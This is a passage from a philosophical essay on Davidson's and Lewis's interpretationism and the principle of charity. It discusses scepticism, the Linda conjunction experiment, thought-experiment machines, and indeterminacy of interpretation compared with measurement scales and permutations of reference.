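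In a 1994 reply, which Byrne quotes, Davidson denied having ever argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation. He said he had argued only that natural languages can be interpreted this way. But if that is merely a fact about the languages people happen to speak, it can't show what it is to have a language. Byrne finds the reply hard to reconcile with Davidson's other work, including his remark that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language".

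Even that stronger remark would not be enough. If other people must be able to learn what any speaker means, they might still have to learn it from other speakers of his language rather than by watching him, especially if he seldom talks. Byrne adds that we can learn something from evidence that doesn't determine it. For example, people learn from a newspaper that a bridge has collapsed, though the editor could have printed the same words by mistake while the bridge was standing.

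These objections make Davidson's evidence look too limited to determine what people believe. They don't affect Lewis's version, which doesn't require that anyone could carry out the interpretation, so Byrne doesn't count Lewis as holding the view he criticises. Lewis also had a different reason for thinking that charity matters. He thought everyone tacitly knows commonplaces about how beliefs and desires relate to perception, to action and to one another. These commonplaces define the words "belief" and "desire", so a person has beliefs only if something in him more or less conforms to them. Charity is one of the principles Lewis drew from these commonplaces.

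### Scepticism and the omniscient interpreter

If the constitutive claim covers truth as well as coherence, nobody could be wrong about nearly everything. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, thought this refuted the claim. He considered it absurd that traditional worries about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, would not even arise.

Davidson welcomed the consequence and defended it with an imaginary interpreter who knows everything about the world but still has to work out what we think about it. Like any other interpreter, she has to be charitable, so she will find that we are mostly right by her standards. Her beliefs about the world are all true, so Davidson concluded that most of ours are true as well.

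But this argument won't persuade anyone who doubts the constitutive claim. Suppose the epistemic claim is true and the constitutive claim is false. The omniscient interpreter then has to find us mostly right, because she has no other way to begin. She could still be mistaken about us, because she knows everything about the world except what we think about it. Davidson can conclude that our beliefs are mostly true only if the interpretation she reaches through charity has to be correct, which is what his opponents deny.

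McGinn's objection isn't decisive either. A worry can arise about something impossible, just as people spent centuries trying to square the circle before anyone proved it couldn't be done.

Davidson's answer to the sceptic is also limited, since at most it rules out our having been wrong about nearly everything all along. He held that what we can think about depends on our history. If surgeons moved a woman's brain to a vat last night, she could still think about tables and chairs, because she has spent decades among them, but nearly everything she now believes about her surroundings would be false. Charity gives her no assurance that this hasn't happened.

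On McGinn's account of Davidson's method, a brain that has always been in a vat has true beliefs about the voltages that stimulate it. A sceptic could accept this and still ask whether her own beliefs are about rain or about voltages. Charity therefore gives us less protection against scepticism than McGinn feared.

### Whose standards the interpreter applies

An interpreter has to use her own judgement about what is reasonable. Suppose a man crosses the street to avoid walking under a ladder. An interpreter who thinks ladders bring bad luck might say that he is avoiding bad luck. Another might say that he is avoiding drips of paint. If both are being charitable by their own standards, and charity makes interpretations right, the truth about the man seems to depend on who is interpreting him.

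Lewis admitted that when we say what Karl ought to believe, we are giving our own opinion. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he asked. This is a good answer to someone who wants to know how to interpret Karl, since nobody can sincerely judge by standards they reject. But it doesn't explain what makes an interpretation correct, because even our best opinion may be wrong.

Davidson argued that the interpreter can't check whether someone shares her norms without first assuming that he mostly does. In her introduction to his essays, the philosopher Marcia Cavell answers a similar charge, that interpreters who rely on their own values make the results subjective. She writes that the charge would be justified only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are "really" like. In practice, the two interpreters of the man in the street share nearly all their standards,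 and they can look for more evidence. If he keeps crossing the street when no painter is there, the second interpreter should reconsider.

Lewis's principle lets Karl believe what we would have believed in his place. Lewis tried to make this more precise with two conditions. A single way of learning from evidence must lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. A single set of basic values must also produce approximately our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. Karl may therefore believe that ladders are unlucky if he grew up hearing about accidents under them. The match is only approximate because upbringing can also affect habits of reasoning and basic values; Lewis's example is whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

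In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), a defence of interpretationism, the philosopher Robert Williams gives the interpreter's opinions no role. He holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes best sense of how someone is disposed to act, given the evidence she has had. Making her consistent is not enough; the interpretation should also make her as good as possible at believing what her evidence supports and acting for good reasons. The superstitious interpreter's standards have no special authority, because what counts as a good reason doesn't depend on the interpreter.

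*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes Williams, who thought it would be "bizarre" to make what people believe depend on an interpreter's own projects and beliefs. We would have beliefs only relative to an interpreter, whose own beliefs would depend on another interpreter, and so on. Williams's version of charity avoids this regress and lets an interpretation be correct whatever anyone thinks of it. However, it requires facts about what people ought to believe and want that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Someone who doubts that such facts exist will also doubt that they determine what Karl wants.

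### Linda the bank teller

Psychologists have found that people make some mistakes in reasoning regularly. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

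- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second statement. But it can't be more probable than the first, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller.

A charitable interpreter could try to explain the mistake away, as Davidson did with the man who called a ketch a yawl. Perhaps the students took the first statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57 percent of people ranked the second statement higher. People might also have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible". But when Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would bet on to win ten dollars,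 56 percent still chose the second. The lower figures suggest that misunderstanding explains only part of the original result.

Stephen Stich, in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), argued that findings like these count against the view that people must be rational to have beliefs. He had earlier given the example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and gives back 11 cents. The boy knows the price and what a quarter is worth, and he thinks he has given the right change. Any interpretation that made these beliefs consistent would have to deny that he has a belief he plainly has.

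In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett compared weaker and stronger principles of charity. The weakest is not to assume in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest is never to interpret them as irrational. They recommended one in between, which is to call people irrational only if we have a well-supported account of what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly. Tversky and Kahneman had such an account of the Linda experiment. They thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group and treating the resemblance as a probability. If Thagard and Nisbett are right, charity is a rule of thumb that psychological evidence can override.

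Davidson's defenders can reply that the experiment takes a great deal of rationality for granted. The students' answer is a mistake only if they understood "bank teller" and "and", and Tversky and Kahneman's explanation also assumes that they took in the description and saw how well it fits a feminist. Davidson's claim is about how rational each person is overall, while the 85 percent figure is the proportion of students who made one mistake. It doesn't measure how much of any one student's reasoning was faulty.

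The result is still awkward for Davidson. He thought that a thinker can't often break logical relations that are simple and easy to grasp, and few rules are simpler than the one these students broke.

Lewis's view requires less rationality. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that critics often mistake it for a demand that people be perfectly rational. Lewis thought the mathematical theory of rational choice describes standards we would like to meet, whereas common sense credits people only with "a modicum of rationality". Everyone knows that people make mistakes, so the commonplaces that define "belief" already allow for them, and the boy selling lemonade is not a problem for Lewis's view.

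Lewis could even allow for someone who is irrational most of the time. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically by considering only the facts about Karl. A state may count as a belief because of what it typically does in people of Karl's kind, even if it does something else in Karl. Davidson's argument from the identity of beliefs makes no such exception, so it implies that a sufficiently disordered Karl would have no beliefs.

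The experiments therefore refute the strongest principles of charity but not the modest version of the constitutive claim. That version is harder to test because neither Davidson nor Lewis said how much irrationality would be too much.

### Machines that behave like believers

Charity might also lead us to attribute beliefs to something that has none. Ned Block described a possible example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

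The judge would think he was talking to an intelligent person, and the most charitable interpretation would credit the machine with opinions on anything he cared to discuss. But Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. The list would be far too long for anyone to write, but a claim about what it is to have beliefs should also hold in cases that are possible only in principle.

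Davidson could agree with Block about this machine. He argued in an essay on Alan Turing's test for thought that typed conversation alone gives an interpreter too little evidence, because she also has to see how the machine's words are connected to the things around it. Block's machine can produce sentences about dogs without being able to recognise one.

Christopher Peacocke's example, from *Sense and Content* (1983), doesn't have this limitation. As Byrne describes it, a computer on Mars controls the movements of a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals stating what a typical human would do, given a certain history and current stimulation. The body therefore behaves exactly as a human would in any circumstances, and can point at a dog as well as talk about one. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just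 a Martian marionette".

Byrne thinks that Peacocke's verdict is debatable and that the Martians are a distraction. We could shrink the computer and put it inside the body's skull without changing anything important. Setting the Martians aside also avoids a regress. If it mattered that thinking beings controlled the body, an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians could think. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of someone else.

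Davidson's requirement that thoughts have a history gives him a partial answer. He imagined lightning in a swamp producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and speak English, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it would never have encountered anything it seemed to talk about. Peacocke's body is in the same position on its first day. But suppose it lives among people and dogs for thirty years. Its behaviour now depends on what has happened to it, as ours does, and an observer would say it had learned from experience. Davidson would then have to either credit it with thoughts or let his interpreter look inside its head.

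Lewis's interpreter already knows what is inside the body, but even she may not be able to rule out that it has beliefs. Elliott reports that Lewis assigned content mainly to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, because we can learn little from common sense about how that system divides into smaller parts. Each new stimulus changes the place that the body's computer has reached in its list of conditionals, and that place helps determine what the body does next. We could treat that place as the state of the body's whole system of beliefs and desires. To rule out this interpretation, Lewis would need to say more about how beliefs produce behaviour than he thought we could learn from common sense.

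An interpretationist could accept that the body has beliefs. If she agrees with Peacocke that it has none, she can follow Byrne's suggestion that certain facts about the inside of the head disqualify a system from having beliefs. But then the most charitable interpretation of the body's behaviour is false, so charity towards a system's behaviour is not enough to make an interpretation correct.

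## Objective but not unique: the comparison with measurement

Two different interpretations of Kurt might both meet whatever standard makes an interpretation correct. Davidson thought interpretations could be objective without being unique, and he did not conclude that the standard must be too loose or that there is no truth about what Kurt thinks. He explained his view by comparing interpretations with measurements of weight and temperature.

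In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) calls knowledge objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone believing it. By this definition, a report that Kurt believes it is raining is objective even though it describes a state of his mind, because it is true or false whatever anyone thinks he believes. Even Kurt can be wrong about his own beliefs. For example, a man may sincerely say he believes the ice will hold, then find that he can't bring himself to step onto it because he doesn't really believe it.

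An interpretation is unique if no other is equally correct. Something can be objective without being unique. Water freezes at 0 °C and also at 32 °F, and both figures are right whatever anyone thinks. Something can also be unique without being objective. If a girl playing alone decides that a tree stump is a bear, there is exactly one right answer to what the stump is in her game, but it is right only because she thinks so.

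### When two interpreters disagree

Suppose two careful interpreters spend years with Kurt and produce different interpretations, and nothing else he could do would favour one over the other. Perhaps one of them is right and nobody will ever know which. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Similarly, there is a fact about whether Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, even though we will never find out what it is.

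*Indeterminacy* means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the interpretations the only correct one. Similarly, the freezing point of water is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, and both are correct. In "Indeterminism and Antirealism" (1997), Davidson used this kind of example to distinguish indeterminacy from underdetermination as Quine understood it. Underdetermined theories conflict, so at most one of them can be true. Davidson held that equally good interpretations don't conflict, just as the two temperatures don't.

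Underdetermination and indeterminacy look the same to interpreters, who have run out of evidence in both cases. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, explains that Davidson inferred indeterminacy from underdetermination by assuming that a radical interpreter's evidence can show everything there is to what people mean.

Gross doubts the premise. After a shock, a woman points towards a bar and says, "I need a drink." She may have a single noun "drink" for any drinkable liquid, and rely on her friend to work out that she wants alcohol. Or she may have two nouns that sound alike, one only for alcohol. Suppose everything she would say and do fits both theories. Researchers could still ask whether someone can lose one noun and keep the other, or record the brain's electrical response to the sentence. Davidson excluded such evidence by limiting his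 interpreter to what an observer could notice "unaided by instruments". But if the recordings supported one theory, the choice between the two would have been underdetermined, not indeterminate. Gross admits this is a toy example, and that brain recordings might not settle the cases Davidson cared about most.

Indeterminacy is also different from vagueness. The word "bald" is vague because a man who has lost half his hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. But a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit can be as exact as we like on both scales. Davidson likewise held that a state of mind need not be vague just because we can describe it in more than one way.

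Relativists would say that each interpretation is true for the interpreter who accepts it. Someone might hold that "Coriander is delicious" is true for Anna and false for Ben, and that neither is mistaken. But temperature readings are relative only to a scale. If an American says it is 32 °F outside and a German says it is 5 °C, at least one of them is wrong, however sure they both are, since 32 °F is 0 °C.

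Other philosophers might say that neither interpretation is true because beliefs are useful fictions. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. There is no such sphere, but the calculations work, and perhaps talk of beliefs helps us predict people in the same way. Davidson held instead that many reports of beliefs are simply true, and Dennett complained that Davidson had made attitudes too real.

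### Which changes of number make no difference

Measurement theory is the mathematical study of how numbers can represent things like length and temperature, and of how much choice we have in assigning them. In *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, Johnson uses temperature as an example. We begin without numbers and suppose only that we can tell whether the step from temperature *a* to temperature *b* is at least as large as the step from *c* to *d*.

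We also assume that these comparisons fit together. For example, if the step from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the step from *x* to *y*, and the step from *b* to *c* is at least as large as the step from *y* to *z*, then the whole step from *a* to *c* must be at least as large as the one from *x* to *z*. With a few more assumptions of this kind, mathematicians can prove two theorems:

- *Representation theorem*: we can assign a number f(*a*) to each temperature *a* so that the step from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the step from *c* to *d* exactly when f(*b*) − f(*a*) ≥ f(*d*) − f(*c*).
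- *Uniqueness theorem*: another assignment g works equally well exactly when g(*a*) = αf(*a*) + β for every temperature *a*, where α and β are fixed numbers and α is greater than 0.

Despite its name, the uniqueness theorem shows that infinitely many assignments are good. We can choose the size of a degree, which fixes α, and where to put zero, which fixes β. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32.

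| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Cool morning | 10 | 50 |
| Warm room | 20 | 68 |
| Hot bath | 40 | 104 |
| Step from morning to room | 10 | 18 |
| Step from room to bath | 20 | 36 |
| Larger step divided by smaller step | 2 | 2 |
| Bath divided by room | 2 | about 1.5 |

The step from the room to the bath is twice the step from the morning to the room on both scales, and it would be on any other scale the theorem allows. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels β, and dividing one step by another cancels α. But the bath is "twice as hot" as the room only in Celsius, because of where that scale has its zero.

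Johnson's test is that a feature of one scale represents something about temperature only if every equally good scale shares it. Features that pass the test are *invariant*. Davidson relied on the same idea in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), where he wrote that "the invariant is the fact of the matter".

Which features are invariant depends on which facts we want the numbers to represent. We can change a scale of weight by multiplying every number by the same positive constant, but not by adding a constant, so "twice as heavy" is true in kilos whenever it is true in pounds. Temperature turned out to have more structure than we can find by comparing temperature differences. Physicists discovered an absolute zero, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts there, the bath is at 313 and the room at 293. The bath's absolute temperature is about 7 percent higher, and this ratio is the same on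 every scale of absolute temperature that starts at absolute zero. So a question may have no answer given one set of facts but have one given a larger set. The same could be true of interpretation if facts about the brain turned out to matter.

Invariance also depends on how we read the numbers. Johnson mentions that we could replace a temperature scale with an exponential one. For example, we could assign 2, 4 and 16 to the morning, the room and the bath, and compare steps by dividing instead of subtracting. We lose no information if everyone knows how to read the new numbers.

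### Sentences in place of numbers

Johnson extends these ideas from numbers to grammars. Linguists can use either brackets or a branching tree to show how the words of a phrase group together. The angles between the branches mean nothing, because the brackets convey the same grouping without angles.

Davidson applied the ideas to attitudes in "What is Present to the Mind?" (1989), beginning with weight. In the time of William I, a pound weighed as much as 12 ounces, an ounce as much as 20 pennies, and a penny as much as 32 grains of wheat, so a pound of anything weighed as much as 7,680 grains. Davidson thought that such comparisons between objects include everything we want to say about weight. Numbers help us keep track of the comparisons, but nobody thinks the number 5 is part of a five-pound bag of flour.

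We use sentences to keep track of beliefs in a similar way. To report what Paul believes, we relate him to a sentence of our own, as in "Paul believes that the Koh-i-Noor diamond is one of the crown jewels." We might want to report any of an endless number of beliefs, so we need an endless supply of things that are related to each other as beliefs are, and our sentences provide it. The belief that everything is white entails that snow is white, and so does the sentence "Everything is white." The belief that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white, and the same holds for the sentence "Snow is white."

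The believer doesn't have to know the sentence we use to report the belief. Davidson's example is Sebastian, who can believe that Naples is north of San Francisco without knowing a word of English. A French speaker would report Paul's belief with a different sentence from ours, which Davidson compared to weighing something in carats instead of ounces.

Davidson went well beyond ordinary translation in "Indeterminism and Antirealism", where he claimed that two sentences can specify the same thought even if nobody would call them roughly synonymous. He thought this could happen if we systematically changed what we take a speaker's words to refer to, or if we attributed an odd remark about a colour to an unusual meaning instead of a mistake. An interpreter must then use one method throughout, just as someone comparing temperatures must keep to one scale. Someone who subtracts the room's 20 °C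 from the bath's 104 °F will think the bath is 84 degrees warmer, which is wrong on both scales.

*A Defense of Derangement* quotes an earlier passage in which Davidson wrote that indeterminacy "marks the fact that certain apparent distinctions are not significant". His example was how much someone values three options. If 1, 2 and 3 capture the meaningful relations between these values, he said, so do −17, −2 and 13. Multiplying the first set of numbers by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, which is the kind of change of scale that the uniqueness theorem for temperature allows.

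### Whether attitudes would still be real

Davidson reports that the philosopher John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of the same thought could both be correct. Fodor also thought indeterminacy threatened the reality of attitudes. Their worry is that if one interpreter says Kurt believes one thing, another says he believes something else, and neither report is better, there seems to be nothing that Kurt really believes.

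Davidson replied that nobody doubts the air has a temperature just because it is both 32 °F and 0 °C. He thought his critics were picturing a belief as an object that the mind grasps. If the words after "believes that" named this object, different sentences would name different objects, and at most one of them could be what Kurt had in mind. Davidson said this was like thinking that the difference between being a yard long and 36 inches long was a difference in the yardstick.

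Temperature is a counterexample to the claim that there can be no fact about something if we can describe it correctly in several ways. So interpretation could be objective without being unique. But this doesn't show that interpretation is like temperature. Two astrologers who gave different accounts of a woman's character could also claim to be using different scales. We would ask them which facts about her both accounts record, and we can ask Davidson the same question about interpretations.

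Some critics object that they know what they mean, even if an interpreter's evidence leaves it open. Davidson agreed that they know, but denied that this favours one interpretation over another. If two interpretations describe the same thought, a speaker who can't say which is right doesn't lack any knowledge of what she means. Similarly, a bather can tell that the water is just as she likes it without knowing whether to call it 40°C or 104°F.

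Gross argues that this reply is consistent. People usually know what they think without observing their own behaviour, but what they know need not conflict with any interpretation that fits all the evidence. A critic would have to find such a conflict to threaten Davidson's position.

Lepore and Ludwig look for one in what the interpreter knows about her own words. Suppose she has two theories that fit the evidence equally well. In one, a speaker's sentence "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit, and in the other it means that Alpha is a squirrel. She knows that "rabbit" and "squirrel" don't mean the same in English, so it seems she can't accept both. Davidson credited a simpler version to the philosopher Ian Hacking. If the sentence is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and also true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel, then Alpha is a rabbit if and only if Alpha is a squirrel.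 That is false if Alpha is a rabbit.

Davidson answered that both theories leave something out. "It is 0 outside" and "It is 32 outside" seem to contradict each other until we add the scales. Similarly, he said, we can take the speaker's utterance to belong to either of two languages, as long as we adjust the rest of our interpretation to match. Lepore and Ludwig objected that the speaker's language would then be identical to two different languages. Gross thinks Davidson could reply that it is also indeterminate which language the speaker is using.

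This reply avoids the contradiction, but it gives languages the role that scales have in measurement. We understand how 0 and 32 can both be right because we know how Celsius and Fahrenheit are related, so Davidson would have to tell us how the two languages are related.

### What all correct interpretations share

We can convert feet into yards by dividing by three, but Piers Rawling points out that there is no such algorithm for converting one interpretation into another. Two interpretations could record the same facts even if nobody had found a rule for converting them, but we would need some other reason to think that they do.

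Rawling therefore asks what stays the same when we change interpretations. When we change from feet to metres, we still measure the same objects, and the longer ones are still longer. When we change interpretations, the attitudes vary, though we might expect them to stay the same. A state that counts as the belief that *p* under one interpretation may count as the belief that *q* under another.

Davidson could say that this is one belief under two descriptions. Rawling replies with an example in which one interpretation treats a movement as a signal and another treats it as a scratch. Suppose a castaway raises her hand to her ear. If she is signalling, she presumably believes that someone is watching and intends to tell them something. If she is only scratching, we need fewer attitudes to explain what she does, and perhaps none. The attitudes in the two interpretations therefore don't match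 up one to one, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Rawling concludes that correct interpretations need to agree only about how the castaway is disposed to behave, where we describe her behaviour and circumstances without mentioning her attitudes. Her beliefs and desires would then be only convenient posits. This would be a serious problem for Davidson, who thought that beliefs and desires cause our actions. The castaway's belief that someone is watching can hardly have caused her to move her hand if, on an equally good interpretation, she has no such belief.

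Rawling also gives a shorter argument that there are no attitudes, because the evidence doesn't determine which attitudes a person has and, on Davidson's view, there is nothing more to those attitudes than the evidence can reveal. Kirk Ludwig is right to find this insufficient. Davidson can say that different sentences represent the same belief, and if the shorter argument worked, similar reasoning would show that nothing has a temperature.

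Ludwig does think the example of the signal and the scratch raises a deeper problem, because there may then be no fixed set of states for us to keep track of with the sentences. He suggests that Davidson could at least keep the principle of charity by applying it to each interpretation as a whole. Each interpretation would have to make most of the beliefs it attributes true, but different interpretations could attribute different beliefs. Charity could then still guide interpreters, but we couldn't use it to work out which beliefs the castaway really has.

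However, Rawling stipulates that both interpretations fit everything the castaway would do. If she is signalling, she will probably repeat the movement when nobody responds and stop when somebody waves back. To maintain that she is only scratching, we would then have to suppose that her ear itches exactly when a signaller would wave. Rawling has shown that Davidson didn't rule out such pairs of interpretations, but not that any exist. But Ludwig doesn't see how to prove that the constraints on a radical interpreter would rule them out.

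*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) is more favourable to Davidson. It distinguishes indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth, and concludes that both have an equivalent in measurement. The comparison is harder to accept for truth. Davidson accepted that two correct interpretations can differ on whether something a person said was true, so he would have to treat the truth of that remark as a product of the chosen scale, like the bath's being "twice as hot" as the room. This would not satisfy a judge who wants to know whether a witness told the truth.

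With temperature, we can prove what is invariant from explicit assumptions about steps. Theorists have proved similar results about probability and utility. But in the essays where Davidson compares interpretation with measurement, he doesn't state assumptions about speakers that would let us prove a representation or uniqueness theorem for whole interpretations, including what people's words mean. Without such assumptions, we have no general way to check whether two interpretations differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

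### Measuring one language with another

Ludwig raises another difficulty with using sentences as a scale. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways because numbers have features that we don't use, such as which of them is zero. For sentences to work in the same way, he argues, the interpreter's language would have to draw distinctions that the speaker's can't. But radical interpretation is supposed to work for any speaker, including one whose language is as rich as the interpreter's.

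Gross doubts that the measuring structure has to be richer than what it measures. It might be enough for the thing being measured to have a non-trivial automorphism, which is a way of rearranging a structure that leaves all its relations as they were. Suppose two rows of identical, evenly spaced fence posts run endlessly in both directions. We can pair the posts in one row, in order, with the posts in the other, then move every pairing along by one. Neighbours are still paired with neighbours, and the order stays the same. So there are endlessly many equally good ways to match the rows, though neither row is richer than the other.

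This shows that Ludwig's difficulty isn't decisive, but a language may not have this kind of symmetry. People say "It is raining" when it rains and "It is snowing" when it snows, so we can't swap these sentences as freely as fence posts. Davidson would need to show that enough of a language can be rearranged despite such connections.

Davidson thought the comparison with measurement was imperfect, for a different reason. Two people can agree about the properties of numbers before they use them to measure anything. But they have to interpret each other to agree about what their sentences mean, so we have no standard for interpretation that doesn't already depend on interpretation.

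Davidson didn't think this made interpretation any less objective. When a metal cylinder kept at Sèvres in France defined the kilogram, nobody could check whether the cylinder weighed a kilogram, but people could still weigh potatoes correctly. He also argued that we get the idea of being right or wrong only by communicating with others, when two people respond to the same things and to each other's responses. He concluded that if our judgements about other people's attitudes weren't objective, no judgements would be.

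Someone could accept that we learn the difference between truth and error from other people and still think we often misjudge what they believe. Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it supports only the objectivity of interpretation. It would work just as well if there were exactly one correct interpretation of each person, so it gives no reason to think there are several.

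## Two interpretations of the same speaker: shifted reference and shifted belief

Davidson accepted that equally correct interpretations of a speaker can differ in two ways. They can differ about what her words refer to while agreeing on when each of her sentences is true. They can also differ on whether something she believes is true. His comparison with measurement fits differences about reference much better than differences about truth.

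### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine's linguist translated "Gavagai" as "Lo, a rabbit" because people assented to it when they saw a rabbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical second linguist, who suspects that these people don't believe in whole objects. He translates it as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" and expects to find evidence against this translation if it is wrong. He never finds any, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts still attached to it. A third linguist could write "Lo, a rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, and fit the evidence equally well.

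Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it and at its present stage. The linguists could point first to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If people say yes, "gavagai" seems not to mean a rabbit part, because the ear and the foot are different parts. But the linguists also have to translate the word for "same", and the second linguist can take it to mean "part of the same rabbit as", which makes yes the right answer.

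Quine concluded that nothing makes "gavagai" refer to rabbits rather than to their parts. Davidson allowed less freedom, because he thought an interpreter could identify words like "every" from patterns of assent and dissent, much as Quine's linguist identifies "and". But even with all the logical words fixed, we can still change what every name and predicate refers to.

### Three cities

Suppose a language has names for only three things, Rome, Milan and Paris, and one predicate, "is in Italy", which is true of Rome and Milan. On a shifted interpretation, each name refers to the next city in that list, so "Rome" refers to Milan, "Milan" refers to Paris, and "Paris" refers back to Rome. We shift the predicate in the same way, so "is in Italy" is now true of Milan and Paris.

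| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome is in Italy" | Rome is one of Rome and Milan | Milan is one of Milan and Paris | True on both |
| "Milan is in Italy" | Milan is one of Rome and Milan | Paris is one of Milan and Paris | True on both |
| "Paris is in Italy" | Paris is one of Rome and Milan | Rome is one of Milan and Paris | False on both |

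The same thing happens in any language of this kind, however many objects it describes. Suppose we move each object *a* to an object *p*(*a*), and never move two objects to the same one. A name that used to refer to *a* now refers to *p*(*a*), and a predicate that used to be true of *a* is now true of *p*(*a*). So the predicate is now true of the name's new referent exactly when it used to be true of the old one.

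We treat "is north of" similarly, making it true of *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*), in that order, exactly when *a* is north of *b*. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values, because these depend only on whether the sentences they are built from are true. Sentences with "everything" keep theirs too, because *p* only rearranges the same collection of objects.

Philosophers call this the *permutation argument*. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, illustrates it by swapping a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal and leaving everything else in place. "Billy is asleep" is then about the Taj Mahal, but it is still true whenever Billy is asleep. Three names can be matched with three cities in six ways, counting the usual one, and ten names can be matched with ten cities in 3,628,800 ways.

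Charity can't help us choose between these interpretations if it concerns only which of the speaker's sentences are true and how they support each other. Stokhof (2003), in *Davidson, indeterminacy and charity*, points out that charity applies to whole sentences. An interpreter and a speaker can therefore share a belief even if there is no unique set of objects their words refer to.

### A hundred miles south

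An interpretation must also be right about circumstances that never arise. If Rome left Italy and joined France, "Rome is in Italy" would become false. But if we define the shifted predicate by listing Milan and Paris, the sentence would stay true, because "Rome" would still refer to Milan and Milan would still be on the list. We can avoid this by defining the predicate as true of a city exactly when the city whose name we reassigned to it is in Italy. The predicate is then true of Milan exactly when Rome is in Italy.

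Davidson's version uses a rule from the start. On his shifted interpretation, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, which is a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is therefore true if there is an Italian city 100 miles north of that patch of sea, which is so in exactly the circumstances, actual or possible, in which Rome is a city in Italy. An interpreter who changes the axioms for "Schnee" and "Rome" one at a time will soon go wrong, but she can change all her axioms together so that the changes cancel out.

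She must then keep to one scheme. Suppose she interprets the names in the usual way but uses the shifted predicate from the three cities. "Rome is in Italy" becomes false, because Rome is neither Milan nor Paris, and "Paris is in Italy" becomes true. Using different schemes for different sentences also makes people's valid inferences invalid. "Something old is in Italy" follows from "Rome is old" and "Rome is in Italy" only if "Rome" refers to the same thing both times. Davidson thought we normally use the shortest scheme without saying so, just as an American who says it must be 70 in this room doesn't add "Fahrenheit".

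The comparison with measurement works best here, because the rule for moving objects gives us what Rawling said we lack, an algorithm for converting one interpretation into another. We can also prove that the truth conditions of every sentence and the logical relations between sentences stay the same. Davidson held that individual words have no meanings of their own and matter only for what they contribute to those truth conditions, so he accepted that we cannot tell which object a person is thinking about.

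### "I know that I mean Rome"

Davidson agreed with the many people who would say they know they mean Rome and not a patch of sea, but he thought this knowledge was compatible with indeterminacy. Anna doesn't confuse Rome with the area 100 miles south of it, and the shifted interpretation doesn't imply that she does. It shifts every reference 100 miles south, so her phrase "the area 100 miles south of Rome" refers to an area 200 miles south of Rome. "Rome" and the longer phrase refer to different places on both interpretations. Anna knows that she can't substitute one for the other, but she can't work out from this where either place is.

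She can't rule out a rival interpretation by insisting, "By 'Rome' I mean Rome." Her statement is true, but she uses the word "Rome" to say what "Rome" refers to, so an interpretation that shifts the word's reference shifts it in both places.

Davidson still thought that people know their own minds in a way nobody else can. Suppose he sincerely says, "The Koh-i-Noor diamond is a crown jewel," and a listener agrees that he is sincere and understands his own words. He knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because her view of what he means is a hypothesis that could be wrong, however well supported. He needs no evidence about what his own words mean, since nobody could interpret a speaker who was generally wrong about that.

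Lepore and Ludwig object that this doesn't explain why people know what they mean. As Gross reports, they argue that interpreters may have to assume something, but that this doesn't make it any clearer why the assumption is true. They add that we never put into words much of what we know about our own minds. If Anna silently decides to skip lunch, she knows what she has decided without first interpreting a sentence.

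These objections weaken Davidson's explanation of self-knowledge, but they don't show that what Anna knows about her own thoughts conflicts with either interpretation.

### What connects a word to a thing

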